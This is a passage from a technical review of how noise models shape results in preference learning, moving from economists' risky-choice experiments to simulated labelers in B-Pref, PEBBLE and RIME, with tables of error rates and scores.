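A correct link doesn't guarantee the best result either. Sun and colleagues generated all their labels from a logistic curve and compared a Bradley-Terry reward model with an ordinary classifier, which learns whether each answer won or lost, treating each one separately. They used 40,000 labels and varied β so that between 5% and 38% of them were wrong. Although the form of the noise stayed the same, the ranking of the methods changed with its amount. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and the classifier held up better as errors increased. With unlimited data on a fixed pool of answers to one prompt, the two models should rank the answers in the same order, since the classifier estimates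 the same average win rates that a Bradley-Terry fit has to match. The reversal must therefore come from how the two models learn from limited data.

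## Risky choice experiments, where the error model changed which theory won

Economists who study risk ask people to choose between two lotteries, such as $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $40, and compare theories by how well they explain the choices. Expected utility theory gives each prize a utility, multiplies it by the prize's probability and adds up the results. Rank-dependent theory distorts the probabilities first, often giving extra weight to the best and worst prizes. Prospect theory also treats gains and losses differently.

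All these theories are deterministic, so they predict that a person who answers the same question twice will give the same answer, unless the two lotteries are equally good. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites several experiments in which people often changed their answers within a short time, including one by Ballinger and Wilcox (1997). Switching rates of 15% to 30% are common. Economists therefore have to add an error model (their term for a noise model) to each theory before they can test it.

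### Slips, added noise and changing preferences

In November 1994, the journal *Econometrica* published two papers back to back that compared expected utility theory with its alternatives but made different assumptions about errors.

Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, assumed that a person has fixed preferences but picks the wrong lottery with the same probability ε in every question. These slips are the same as uniform flips. If they are independent, a person switches between two repetitions of a question with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so switching rates of 15% to 30% imply slip rates of about 8% to 18%.

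*Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (Hey and Orme, 1994) instead added noise to the difference in value between the two lotteries, as the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models do. Economists often call this the Fechner model.

In 1995, Loomes and Sugden proposed a random preference model, in which a person draws a utility function before each choice and applies it without error. Each function may be more or less cautious than the last. This is close to the view that label noise comes from disagreement among annotators, except that the variation occurs within one person. Researchers can't distinguish the two using a dataset that doesn't record who gave each answer.

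### How noise can imitate a rival theory

Let A be $30 for sure and B an 80% chance of $40. Dividing the chances of winning by four gives C, a 25% chance of $30, and D, a 20% chance of $40. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, this also divides both expected utilities by four, so anyone who follows expected utility and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. Many people choose A and D instead. This is the common ratio effect, a form of the Allais paradox and leading evidence against expected utility.

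Added noise can produce the same pattern in a person who follows expected utility exactly. Suppose logistic noise leads this person to choose A 80% of the time. The utility gap between A and B, multiplied by β, is then ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap between C and D is a quarter of that, so the person chooses C only 59% of the time. If the errors are independent, 33% of the answer pairs will be A with D, and 12% will be B with C. Under the slip model, these two inconsistent pairs would be equally common, because each requires one slip. An economist who assumed slips would therefore wrongly take the surplus of A with D as evidence for a rival theory.

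Blavatskyy (2007), in *Stochastic expected utility theory*, reproduced the common ratio effect with a different kind of error. In his theory, errors never push a lottery's perceived value above its best prize or below its worst, so people tend to overvalue lotteries worth little more than their worst prize.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, concluded that researchers can infer little about people's preferences from existing choice data without strong assumptions about noise. They asked 900 online participants to value lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio preference.

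Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations depend on the noise model too. Under added noise, comparing average valuations is biased unless people are exactly neutral toward risk. They propose checking whether most people choose A and most also choose D. In the example above, the majorities choose A and C, so this test correctly finds no violation. They prove that the test is unbiased under added noise, under random expected utility (a version of random preferences), and, with further assumptions, under some other models.

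In a survey of 143 experiments, 78% had results consistent with the common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid find that 41% show it under the majority test and 7% show the reverse. Added noise could therefore explain much of the apparent evidence against expected utility, but not all. In the choice data of McGranaghan and colleagues, the majority test finds the effect in 10% of cases and the reverse in another 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the lower rate to a wider range of prizes and probabilities than in earlier experiments.

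### Experiments that crossed theories with error models

The two 1994 papers reached different conclusions. Camerer and Harless analyzed several thousand choices from 23 datasets and found that four theories offered the best trade-offs between simplicity and fit: expected value, expected utility, prospect theory and "mixed fanning", in which people become more cautious as lotteries improve in one range and less cautious in another. Expected utility fitted well when the two lotteries in a choice had the same possible prizes and poorly otherwise.

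Hey and Orme asked 80 people 100 questions on each of two occasions. The 200 choices from each person were enough to fit 11 theories to each person separately (Harrison and Rutström, 2009, *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*). For many of these people, Hey and Orme could not establish that several of the more general theories were better than expected utility. The papers used different data as well as different error models, so comparing them doesn't show how much the error model mattered.

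*Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) compared the three error models in one experiment, in which participants answered each question twice. The slip model generally performed poorly. The other two models differ most on questions where one lottery is plainly better, such as a 55% chance of $10 against a 50% chance of $10. If utility equals dollars and β is 1, the lotteries differ by only 0.5 in expected utility, so the added-noise model predicts that people choose the worse one 38% of the time. The random-preference model predicts that nobody does, because every utility function that increases with money favors the 55% chance. Participants did sometimes choose the worse lottery, but less often than the added-noise model predicted. Loomes and Sugden also found regularities that expected utility could not explain when combined with any of the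 three error models.

Combining error models can help with such mistakes. In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (1998) fitted several combinations to data from two samples of 46 people, who each answered 90 questions. Rank-dependent theory won when combined with random preferences and a small chance of a slip. As participants gained experience, they slipped less often and their choices moved closer to expected utility, so the evidence for rank-dependent theory was weaker among experienced participants.

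The error model can also affect which version of prospect theory fits best. Stott (2006) built 256 versions from 20 component functions, some of which were error models, and fitted them all to experimental data. The components interacted significantly, so a researcher could not reliably pick the best version of each one separately. The best combination used logit errors, a power function for the value of prizes and a probability distortion that Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998.

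*Models of stochastic choice and decision theories* (Blavatskyy and Pogrebna, 2010) makes the broadest comparison, combining each of seven theories with each of five error models. The theories' ranking by fit and their estimated parameters both depended on the error model. All seven fitted significantly better with either a random utility model or an added-noise model with bounded errors that vary in size. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna point out that economists had usually compared theories under a single error model, or varied the error model for only one or two theories. Studies by Hey and by Loomes in 2005, for example, examined how error models affect estimates of risk preferences.

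Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five error models and suggested that, for predicting choices, the error model may matter far more than whether the theory is expected utility or rank-dependent.

### When greater risk aversion predicts more risk-taking

Adding noise to a theory can also produce predictions that contradict it. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015 working paper; final version 2018) compares $5 for sure with a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. It uses a standard formula in which a prize of z dollars has utility z^(1−ω) / (1 − ω), or ln z when ω = 1, where ω measures risk aversion. People with ω below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, and everyone else prefers the $5.

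When ω = 1, the gamble has a utility of 0.1 × ln 60 = 0.41 and the $5 has a utility of ln 5 = 1.61. The gap is −1.20, so a logit model with β = 1 predicts that the person gambles with probability σ(−1.20), or 23%. When ω = 5, the utilities are −0.2250 and −0.0004. The gap is −0.22, and the predicted chance of gambling rises to 44%, even though this person dislikes risk much more. Higher risk aversion flattens the utility function, which shrinks the gap, while the noise stays the same size.

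The table gives the predicted chance of gambling under three models. The dollar-value model adds logit noise with β = 1 to the amount of money the person considers as good as the gamble. The random-preference model adds logistic noise with a scale of 0.4 to ω.

| Risk aversion ω | Utility gap | Noise on utility | Noise on dollar value | Random preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87.0% | 87.0% | 61.4% |
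| 0.5 | −1.12 | 24.5% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22.0% | 4.4% | 19.6% |
| 1 | −1.20 | 23.1% | 2.9% | 11.5% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33.1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44.4% | 1.8% | below 0.1% |

With noise on utility, ω values of 0.5 and 1.15 both predict gambling 24.5% of the time, so we can't infer which value is correct from how often a person gambles on this question. The predicted rate never falls below 22%. If β is fixed at 1, a person who always takes the $5 gets an estimated ω of about 0.75, however cautious they are. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that whenever the noise is independent and has the same distribution for each option, the problem affects every pair in which one gamble is riskier than the other, under this utility formula and another common one.

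They then fitted two error models, one with added noise and one with random preferences, to choices by 253 people. Average estimated risk aversion (ω) was 0.66 with added noise and 0.75 with random preferences. The gap was larger among the most risk-averse participants, whose estimates were 1.46 with added noise and 1.87 with random preferences. The choice of error model hardly affected estimates of impatience in the same group of people, which were 0.27 and 0.26.

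In *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, Conte and Hey object that a lower estimate is not necessarily biased, because nobody knows these people's true risk aversion. To test the models on known preferences, they took the earlier estimates as the truth and simulated 1,000 sets of answers to the same questions under each error model. They then fitted both models to both kinds of data. When added noise with ω = 0.661 generated the answers, the added-noise fit gave 0.661 on average and the random-preference fit gave 0.696. When random preferences with an average ω of 0.752 generated them, the added-noise fit gave 0.676 and the random-preference fit gave 0.752. In both cases, the model that had generated the answers also fitted better on average.

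These results support Conte and Hey's claim that a correctly specified added-noise model can recover the truth despite the problem. They also show that fitting the wrong error model gives the wrong answer. The real estimates look more like the simulations with random preferences, where the added-noise fit was about 0.68 and the random-preference fit was 0.75. If added noise had generated the real data, the random-preference estimate should have been near 0.70. This comparison assumes that one of the two models is right.

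### Repairs and objections to them

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend random preference models, which always predict less risk-taking as risk aversion rises. Conte and Hey respond that these models are hard to estimate when people differ in more than one parameter, and that they must include a chance of random error to account for plainly mistaken choices.

Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, proposed "contextual utility", which divides the utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes in the pair. For the gamble above, the scaled gap falls from −0.08 at ω = 0.5 to −0.29 at 1, −0.71 at 2 and −0.90 at 5, so the predicted chance of gambling keeps falling as ω rises. In one dataset, this model predicted choices as well as or better than other error models. Apesteguia and Ballester show that contextual utility can still fail when the gambles have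 more than three possible prizes between them.

Another repair is to measure the gap in money. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, add noise to a risk premium, the amount you would have to subtract from the safer option to make it no better than the riskier one. This works for any choice between a gamble and a sure amount, as in the dollar-value column above. Adding noise to each lottery's dollar value instead can fail when both options are risky.

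Keffert and Schweizer also argue that Apesteguia and Ballester's requirement is too strict. Suppose someone adds a small fair bet to a lottery's best prize. An extremely cautious person judges lotteries almost entirely by their worst prize and so hardly minds the change, while a moderately cautious person minds it more. A model that predicts more random choices from the extremely cautious person therefore correctly reflects that person's weak preference.

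The problem also shrinks if economists estimate β instead of fixing it. When Keffert and Schweizer used one noise scale for everyone, their estimates of individual risk aversion bunched in a narrow range. When they gave each person a separate scale, the estimates mostly agreed with those from other models. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, likewise find that estimating β together with risk aversion can compensate for the change in utility gaps. The distortion can return when groups of questions have different utility scales but the model allows only one β.

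### What carries over to reward learning

Researchers can use the same crossed design with simulated labelers. They can test every learning method with every noise model and look for changes in the methods' ranking as well as in the average score.

The monotonicity problem also affects simulated labelers with an adjustable bias. Suppose a researcher gives the myopic labeler Boltzmann-rational noise with β = 0.1. If one 50-step clip earns one point more than another at every step, the gap in discounted return is 50 for a labeler with no discounting and 9.95 for one with γ = 0.9. The error rate rises from 0.7% to 27%, although both labelers agree on which clip is better. An experiment on short-sightedness would therefore need a different β for each γ to keep error rates equal.

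The plainly worse lotteries suggest another way simulated labelers may be unrealistic. If two chatbot answers differ only by a typo, the difference in reward may be tiny, so a Bradley-Terry labeler would choose almost at random. A person who noticed the typo would rarely pick the worse answer. How hard people find a comparison may therefore depend on how easily they can see the difference, as well as on how much it matters.

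The rankings of the theories do not carry over to preference learning. A theory won in these experiments by fitting choices, and a flexible theory can do that by compensating for a poor error model. In a simulation, the researcher can check whether a method recovered the true reward, but the researcher also chose the noise model, so success is not evidence of which errors people make. Expected utility ties the choice between A and B to the choice between C and D, which is why noise could look like a violation of the theory. A reward model that fits a separate score for each option has no such constraint, so noise distorts its scores instead.

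Random preferences also leave no single true reward to recover. Keffert and Schweizer note that added noise conveniently splits behavior into preferences, which a policymaker should satisfy, and errors, which the policymaker should ignore. But if a person's preferences really vary from one choice to the next, or if annotators really disagree, the variation is part of what they want. A simulated test that scores agents on one true reward counts that variation as error.

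## B-Pref: two algorithms and six scripted teachers

Before 2021, researchers in preference-based robot control usually tested their methods with a noiseless simulated labeler. Christiano and colleagues did so in their simulated tasks, as did the paper that introduced PEBBLE, a leading algorithm at the time. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic because people make several kinds of errors. B-Pref tested two algorithms with six simulated labelers, which it calls teachers. This resembles the crossed design economists used for theories of risky choice, but with more noise models than methods.

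### How SimTeacher answers a question

All six labelers run on one program, SimTeacher. The program receives two segments (short clips of the agent's behavior), adds up the true reward in each, and goes through four steps:

1. **Skip.** If neither segment earns at least δ_skip, the program gives no answer, like a person who sees nothing worth preferring in either clip.
2. **Tie.** If the two totals differ by less than δ_equal, the program declares a tie. The reward model's loss on a tie is lowest when it gives both segments the same score.
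3. **Choice.** Otherwise the program draws a winner from the Boltzmann-rational formula with rationality coefficient β. If γ is below 1, it first discounts the earlier rewards, as already described for the myopic labeler.
4. **Slip.** The program reverses the choice with probability ε.

Each labeler changes at most one setting of the noiseless one.

| Labeler | Setting | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds | Always picks the segment with more reward |
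| Stoc | β = 1 | Makes Bradley-Terry errors |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Flips 10% of answers |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | Declines to compare two poor segments |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | Declares close pairs ties |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Favors the end of the clip, without randomness |

The two thresholds change during training because Lee and colleagues set them to 10% of what the current agent earns in an average segment. If the agent earns 800 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment earns 40, and Equal labels two segments a tie when their rewards differ by less than 4.

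Changing one setting at a time isolates its effect, but real people probably combine several of these habits, and the settings would interact. For example, Stoc makes most of its errors on close pairs. A labeler that combined Stoc with Equal would mark many of those pairs as ties instead of choosing between them, so its remaining answers would be more accurate than Stoc's.

### PEBBLE and PrefPPO

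PrefPPO is Lee and colleagues' version of the method of Christiano and colleagues, with PPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO learns only from the agent's recent behavior. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which also learns from stored experience. Whenever PEBBLE updates its reward model, it recalculates the rewards for all stored experience so that they reflect the latest labels.

PEBBLE also introduced a practice period before the first question, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This gives the labeler more varied behavior to compare. To compare the two algorithms fairly, Lee and colleagues added this practice period to PrefPPO and chose questions the same way for both.

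B-Pref tests the algorithms on two walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (Walker and Quadruped) and two robot arm tasks from Meta-World (Button Press and Sweep Into). For each combination, it reports the interquartile mean of ten runs, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. The score is normalized return in the walking tasks and success rate in the arm tasks.

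PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO on most tasks, with the largest margins on those using the robot arm. Lee and colleagues describe the exceptions by task and mention no labeler that reversed the ranking. The two algorithms train their reward models with the same loss and differ mainly in how the agent learns from the rewards, so comparing them was a weak test of whether the noise model can change the ranking of methods that handle labels differently.

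Both algorithms often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two labelers that make random errors. Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the damage from Mistake by training on softened labels of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, but this barely helped. Those labels correspond to a 5% flip rate, half of Mistake's actual rate.

On Quadruped, Equal and Skip both led to better results than Oracle, so perfect answers don't always produce the best performance. Equal probably helps because Oracle gives the same answer whether one segment is slightly better or far better, while a tie trains the reward model to give two segments similar scores.

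Myopic is the only one of the six teachers with a systematic bias, and these tasks may understate the harm that bias can do. With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the total weight. If a robot walks steadily, those ten steps look much like the other forty, so Myopic and Oracle will usually agree. The bias would matter more in tasks where a segment can begin badly and end well.

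### Choosing the questions

Lee and colleagues also compared ways of selecting pairs for the labeler, using PEBBLE on Quadruped:

- Uniform sampling picks pairs at random.
- Disagreement sampling picks pairs on which three reward models make different predictions.
- Entropy sampling picks pairs for which one reward model's prediction is closest to 50%.
- Coverage sampling picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another.

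Lee and colleagues also tested coverage combined with disagreement or entropy. Disagreement and entropy sampling gave the best results, while coverage sampling was slower than uniform sampling and no better. They state this as a general result for Quadruped and don't name any labeler as an exception.

B-Pref examines the Equal labeler more closely and finds that it declared more ties when disagreement or entropy sampling chose the questions, which confirms that these methods favor close pairs. The agents still earned more reward than those trained on uniformly sampled questions.

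The same close pairs would cause more trouble under Stoc. In the example above, Equal declares a tie when the gap is below 4. If gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 4, Stoc mislabels 17% of these pairs, but fewer than 2% at any wider gap. Disagreement and entropy sampling should therefore lose more of their advantage under Stoc than under Mistake.

In the main text, Lee and colleagues compared feedback schedules, which set when questions are asked, with the Oracle labeler only. One kept the number of questions per session constant, one started with twice as many and decreased, and one started with half as many and increased. None was much better than the others in most tasks. This result could change with Stoc. An untrained agent earns little reward, so the reward gaps between its segments tend to be small, and Stoc makes more errors when the gaps are small. A schedule with many early questions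 would then collect worse labels than one with many late questions, whereas under Mistake the error rate would be the same for both.

### The same β on different reward scales

Lee and colleagues made the Skip and Equal thresholds adaptive because reward scales differ between tasks. They kept β at 1 in every task, although these differences also affect Stoc.

The reward formulas in *Residual Reward Models* show how large the effect can be. The reward per step is at most 1 in the walking tasks and 10 in the Meta-World tasks. Lee and colleagues used 50-step segments for walking and 25-step segments for Meta-World, so a segment's total reward is at most 50 in walking and 250 in Meta-World. *Residual Reward Models* uses 50-step segments in Meta-World, which raises the maximum to 500.

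The table shows how often Stoc errs when one segment beats the other by 2% of the maximum. It also gives the overall error rate if gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 20% of the maximum, and the β that would make this rate 10%, the same as Mistake's.

| Task and segment length | Gap of 2% | Error rate at that gap | Overall error rate | β for 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 50 steps | 1 | 26.9% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
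| Meta-World, 25 steps | 5 | 0.67% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| Meta-World, 50 steps | 10 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 0.07 |

The even spread of gaps is an assumption, and real gaps will be distributed differently. But the differences between rows come only from the reward scale. With β = 1, Stoc makes about five times as many errors in the walking tasks as in Lee and colleagues' Meta-World tasks, even when the segments differ by the same proportions.

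In Button Press, a step with the button fully pressed earns about 7 points more than a step with the hand resting on it. If two segments differ only in that one has a full press at a step where the other has a resting hand, Stoc picks the wrong segment about once in 1,100 comparisons. Most of its errors in this task must therefore occur on pairs where neither segment contains a press.

B-Pref's comparison of Stoc and Mistake therefore does not separate the effect of the form of the errors from the effects of their number and timing. Stoc's error rate can change as the agent improves, while Mistake's stays at 10%. Matching the two rates would require a separate β for each task, adjusted as the agent improves.

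### PEBBLE against its successors

The clearest sign that the choice of labeler can change a ranking comes from a later paper. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, introduced a method for filtering out bad labels and compared it with PEBBLE and three algorithms designed to learn from fewer labels:

- SURF adds training pairs that the reward model has labeled itself.
- RUNE encourages the agent to explore where the reward model is uncertain.
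- MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well it helps the agent learn.

The table below compares PEBBLE with MRN. Walker and Quadruped scores are average returns out of 1,000, and Hammer scores are success rates in percent. The Mistake column averages scores across five error rates, up to 30%.

| Task | Algorithm | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | PEBBLE | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 692 |
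| Walker | MRN | 914 | 943 | 920 | 882 | 537 |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 209 |
| Quadruped | MRN | 683 | 667 | 653 | 526 | 140 |
| Hammer | PEBBLE | 37 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 26 |
| Hammer | MRN | 67 | 44 | 52 | 42 | 6 |

MRN is ahead in all three tasks with the Oracle labeler, so a researcher who tested only on noiseless labels would have picked it. With the Mistake labeler, PEBBLE is ahead in all three, and on Quadruped and Hammer it also leads with every other imperfect labeler.

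Many of the individual comparisons are weak. The first four columns average only five runs, and the results varied widely between runs. On Quadruped with Oracle, MRN's lead of 63 points is about half the standard error of the difference.

The evidence from Mistake is stronger because PEBBLE had a higher average than SURF, RUNE and MRN in all six tasks that Cheng and colleagues tested, with ten runs at each error rate. They conclude that algorithms designed to need fewer labels rely too heavily on those labels being correct. This makes sense for SURF, because a reward model that has learned from wrong labels may repeat their errors in the labels it generates.

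This reversal shows that adding errors can change which algorithm looks best. It doesn't show that the form of the errors matters, because Cheng and colleagues did not test Stoc. Comparing Mistake with a Stoc labeler that had the same error rates would have tested this directly.

### Can a reward function explain flipped labels?

*Residual Reward Models* claims that no reward function can explain flipped labels. This is true if the reward model uses a logistic link, as the earlier example with three options showed.

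However, the true reward explains the flips perfectly under a different link, one that equals 0.9 whenever the first option is better and 0.1 whenever it is worse. A suitable reward function therefore exists, and the problem is that the labels don't match the logistic curve.

The claim is also too strong if "explain" means finding a reward that agrees with every label. Labels rule out such a reward only when they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If three segments are almost equally good, a Bradley-Terry labeler produces a cycle 25% of the time, compared with 9% for a labeler that flips 10% of labels. If every segment appears in just one pair, no cycle can form, so a sufficiently flexible reward model can fit all the labels, including the wrong ones.

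The paper tests its own method with both kinds of noise. The method starts from a rough reward, such as the negative distance between the robot's hand and the button, and uses preferences to learn a correction. On Button Press with Stoc, the version with a hand-written starting reward succeeded 98.5% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the baselines without a starting reward. The rates were 98.8% and 16.0% with 10% flips, and 46.0% and 2.3% with 15% flips.

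The baseline results don't establish that flips are far more harmful than Bradley-Terry errors, because the tests also differed in algorithm and training length. The baseline was PEBBLE after 300,000 training steps in the Stoc test and MRN after 500,000 steps in the flip tests. With 50-step segments and β = 1, Stoc probably also gave far fewer wrong answers than the flip labelers. Within each test, the methods faced the same labeler, so the experiment does show that a good starting reward helps under each kind of noise.

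### Which labelers later papers use

Many researchers continued to use a noiseless labeler after B-Pref appeared. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) takes its labels directly from the true reward. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares learning from ratings with a baseline trained on noiseless preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) labels its Meta-World pairs by total reward.

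Labelers that follow the true reward can still differ in how they add it up. The labeler in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, so early steps count most, whereas B-Pref's Myopic teacher gives more weight to later steps.

Cheng and colleagues come closest to using all six labelers, with five. They list Equal, Skip, Myopic and Mistake as B-Pref's noisy labelers and omit Stoc, the only one whose errors match the assumptions of a Bradley-Terry reward model. They concentrated on Mistake because it had done the most damage, and they expected a method that could handle it to handle easier cases too. That is reasonable for the number of errors but may not hold for the type of error, because wrong labels are easier for a filter to detect on clear-cut pairs than on close ones.

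Some recent papers design their own labelers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) simulates four experts who label separate pairs. Three have β = 1, and the fourth either answers randomly (β = 0) or tends to pick the worse segment (β = −1). If the first three made no errors, a random fourth expert would make 12.5% of all labels wrong, and one that almost always picked the worse segment would make nearly 25% wrong. The two conditions therefore differ in the number of errors as well as in whether the fourth expert answers randomly or favors the worse segment. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* instead makes errors depend on features of the segments.

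Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, combined all five of B-Pref's imperfect labelers. Their method groups users with similar tastes and trains one policy per group. It learns from judgments of single segments as good or bad, so they adapted the noise to that format. They drew one noise type at random for each label and reported that the noise altered 16% of labels at the lower setting and 28% at the higher one. Their method largely kept its lead over the alternatives at both settings. Reporting the share of altered labels avoids the ambiguity of a fixed β, but mixing the noise types makes it impossible to tell which one did the most harm.

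Other papers vary only the error rate. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tests rates from 0 to 20% and, like Cheng and colleagues, cites B-Pref as evidence that 10% label error can seriously damage performance. It also notes that human labelers disagree about 25% of the time. The 10% figure comes from the Mistake teacher, which errs as often on obvious comparisons as on close ones. If people disagree mostly about segments of similar quality, a 25% disagreement rate could do less damage than the B-Pref result suggests.

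## RIME: a noise filter tested on errors that are not random

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME for labelers that flip answers at a fixed rate, and it beat PEBBLE in most of their tests. A later paper kept the error rate fixed but moved the errors to particular kinds of pairs. On one task, this change dropped RIME from first to last among four methods.

### How RIME sorts labels

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE. Before each update of the reward model, the filter compares every label with the model's current prediction, using KL divergence. For a definite answer, this equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. The divergence is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1.

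RIME trains on labels whose divergence from the model's prediction is below a lower threshold. It reverses a label if the divergence exceeds 6.9, which means the model gave the labeler's choice a probability below one in a thousand. It leaves out labels between the two thresholds but reconsiders them at the next update.

The lower threshold is

−ln ρ + ρ/2 + w·s,

where ρ is the largest divergence among the labels used in the last update, s is the standard deviation of the divergences, and the weight w falls from 3 to 1 during training. The last term makes the filter lenient at first, when the agent's behavior is changing quickly and even correct labels may surprise the model.

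The first two terms come from a short proof. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ) and each wrong label at most 1 − e^(−ρ). The divergence of a wrong label is therefore at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. If ρ is 0.1, correct labels have divergences of at most 0.1 and wrong ones at least 2.35, so they are easy to separate.

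Like any filter that relies on confident predictions, RIME misses wrong labels on close pairs. If the model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, the divergence between the label and the prediction is 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong.

RIME also gives the reward model a warm start. During the practice period before the first question, the model learns to predict the agent's exploration reward, so it doesn't begin from random weights when labels arrive. On Walker with 30% of labels flipped, PEBBLE's return was 431. Adding only the warm start raised it to 483, adding only the filter raised it to 457, and adding both raised it to 741. On Button Press, most of the gain came from the filter, which raised the success rate from 22% to 65% by itself and to 80% with the warm start.

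### Results under uniform flips

RIME's average score over flip rates of up to 30% was higher than PEBBLE's on five of six tasks and nearly the same on HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs (602 against 605). It was much higher on Quadruped (416 against 209) and Button Press (86% success against 50%).

Cheng and colleagues also compared RIME with a simpler filter that drops a growing share of the labels with the highest loss. With 30% of labels flipped, the simpler filter nearly matched RIME on Quadruped and Button Press but did much worse on Walker and Hammer.

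Filtering did not remove the need for more labels. On Walker with 30% flips, RIME earned 493 with 500 labels and 741 with 1,000.

In another test, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. The students' errors were probably not uniform, so the result suggests that RIME can cope with some kinds of non-uniform error. But the test covered only one task with few labels, and Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that are closer to human ones.

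### The same number of errors on different pairs

Li, Kethireddy and Das ran such a test in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They started with noiseless labels and reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of them, using several rules to decide which:

- **Similarity errors** fall on segments that look alike. The example formula gives a flip probability of min(1, 1/D), where D is the squared distance between the two segments. One version measures distance on the raw data and another on a compressed representation, or embedding, from a neural network.
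- **Magnitude errors** depend on the difference Δ between the average joint torques in the two segments (in Meta-World, the movement of the robot's hand). The flip probability is σ(sign(Δ) × ln(1 + |Δ|)).
- **Margin errors** fall where the reward model is least certain. The labeler reverses every answer for which |Ĝ(A) − Ĝ(B)| < t, where Ĝ is the total reward that the model predicts for a segment. The threshold t sets the error rate.
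- **Hybrid errors** fall on the pairs with the highest value of α × f + (1 − α) × u, where f scores similarity or magnitude, u scores the model's uncertainty, and α sets the balance.

The magnitude formula alone cannot have produced these error rates of 10% to 40%, so the experiments must have included another step. Swapping the two segments changes the flip probability from q to 1 − q, so if their order is random, the formula reverses half of all labels.

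Li and colleagues tested RIME on three locomotion tasks and three Meta-World tasks, with five runs per condition. The table shows RIME's average return on the locomotion tasks at two error rates.

| Errors | Walker, 20% | Walker, 40% | HalfCheetah, 20% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 20% | Quadruped, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 633 | 120 | 555 | 309 | 328 | 102 |
| Similarity, raw distance | 658 | 360 | 568 | 270 | 278 | 89 |
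| Similarity, embedding | 814 | 94 | 532 | 212 | 317 | 130 |
| Magnitude | 723 | 271 | 594 | 114 | 419 | 107 |
| Margin | 674 | 113 | 455 | 2.2 | 340 | 120 |
| Raw-distance hybrid | 660 | 170 | 508 | 0.04 | 231 | 91 |
| Embedding hybrid | 639 | 84 | 410 | 251 | 371 | 120 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 560 | 90 | 497 | 79 | 312 | 58 |

The clearest result is on HalfCheetah with 40% errors. RIME scored 308.5 under uniform flips, but only 2.2 under margin errors and 0.04 under raw-distance hybrid errors, which means the robot hardly ran in those two cases. The standard deviation under uniform flips was 102, so the drop was more than six standard errors.

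The Meta-World results also depend on where the errors fall. On Button Press with 40% errors, the return was 68 under margin errors, 1,238 under uniform flips and 2,907 under magnitude errors. The three error types ranked in the same order on the other two Meta-World tasks at this rate. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to recognize magnitude errors because they share a visible feature.

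They also created adversarial errors, which reverse the labels most likely to pass RIME's filter. With these included, the structured errors gave a lower average return than uniform flips in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but only 11 of 32 on Walker. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and all comparisons at the same error rate on the same task share a single uniform baseline.

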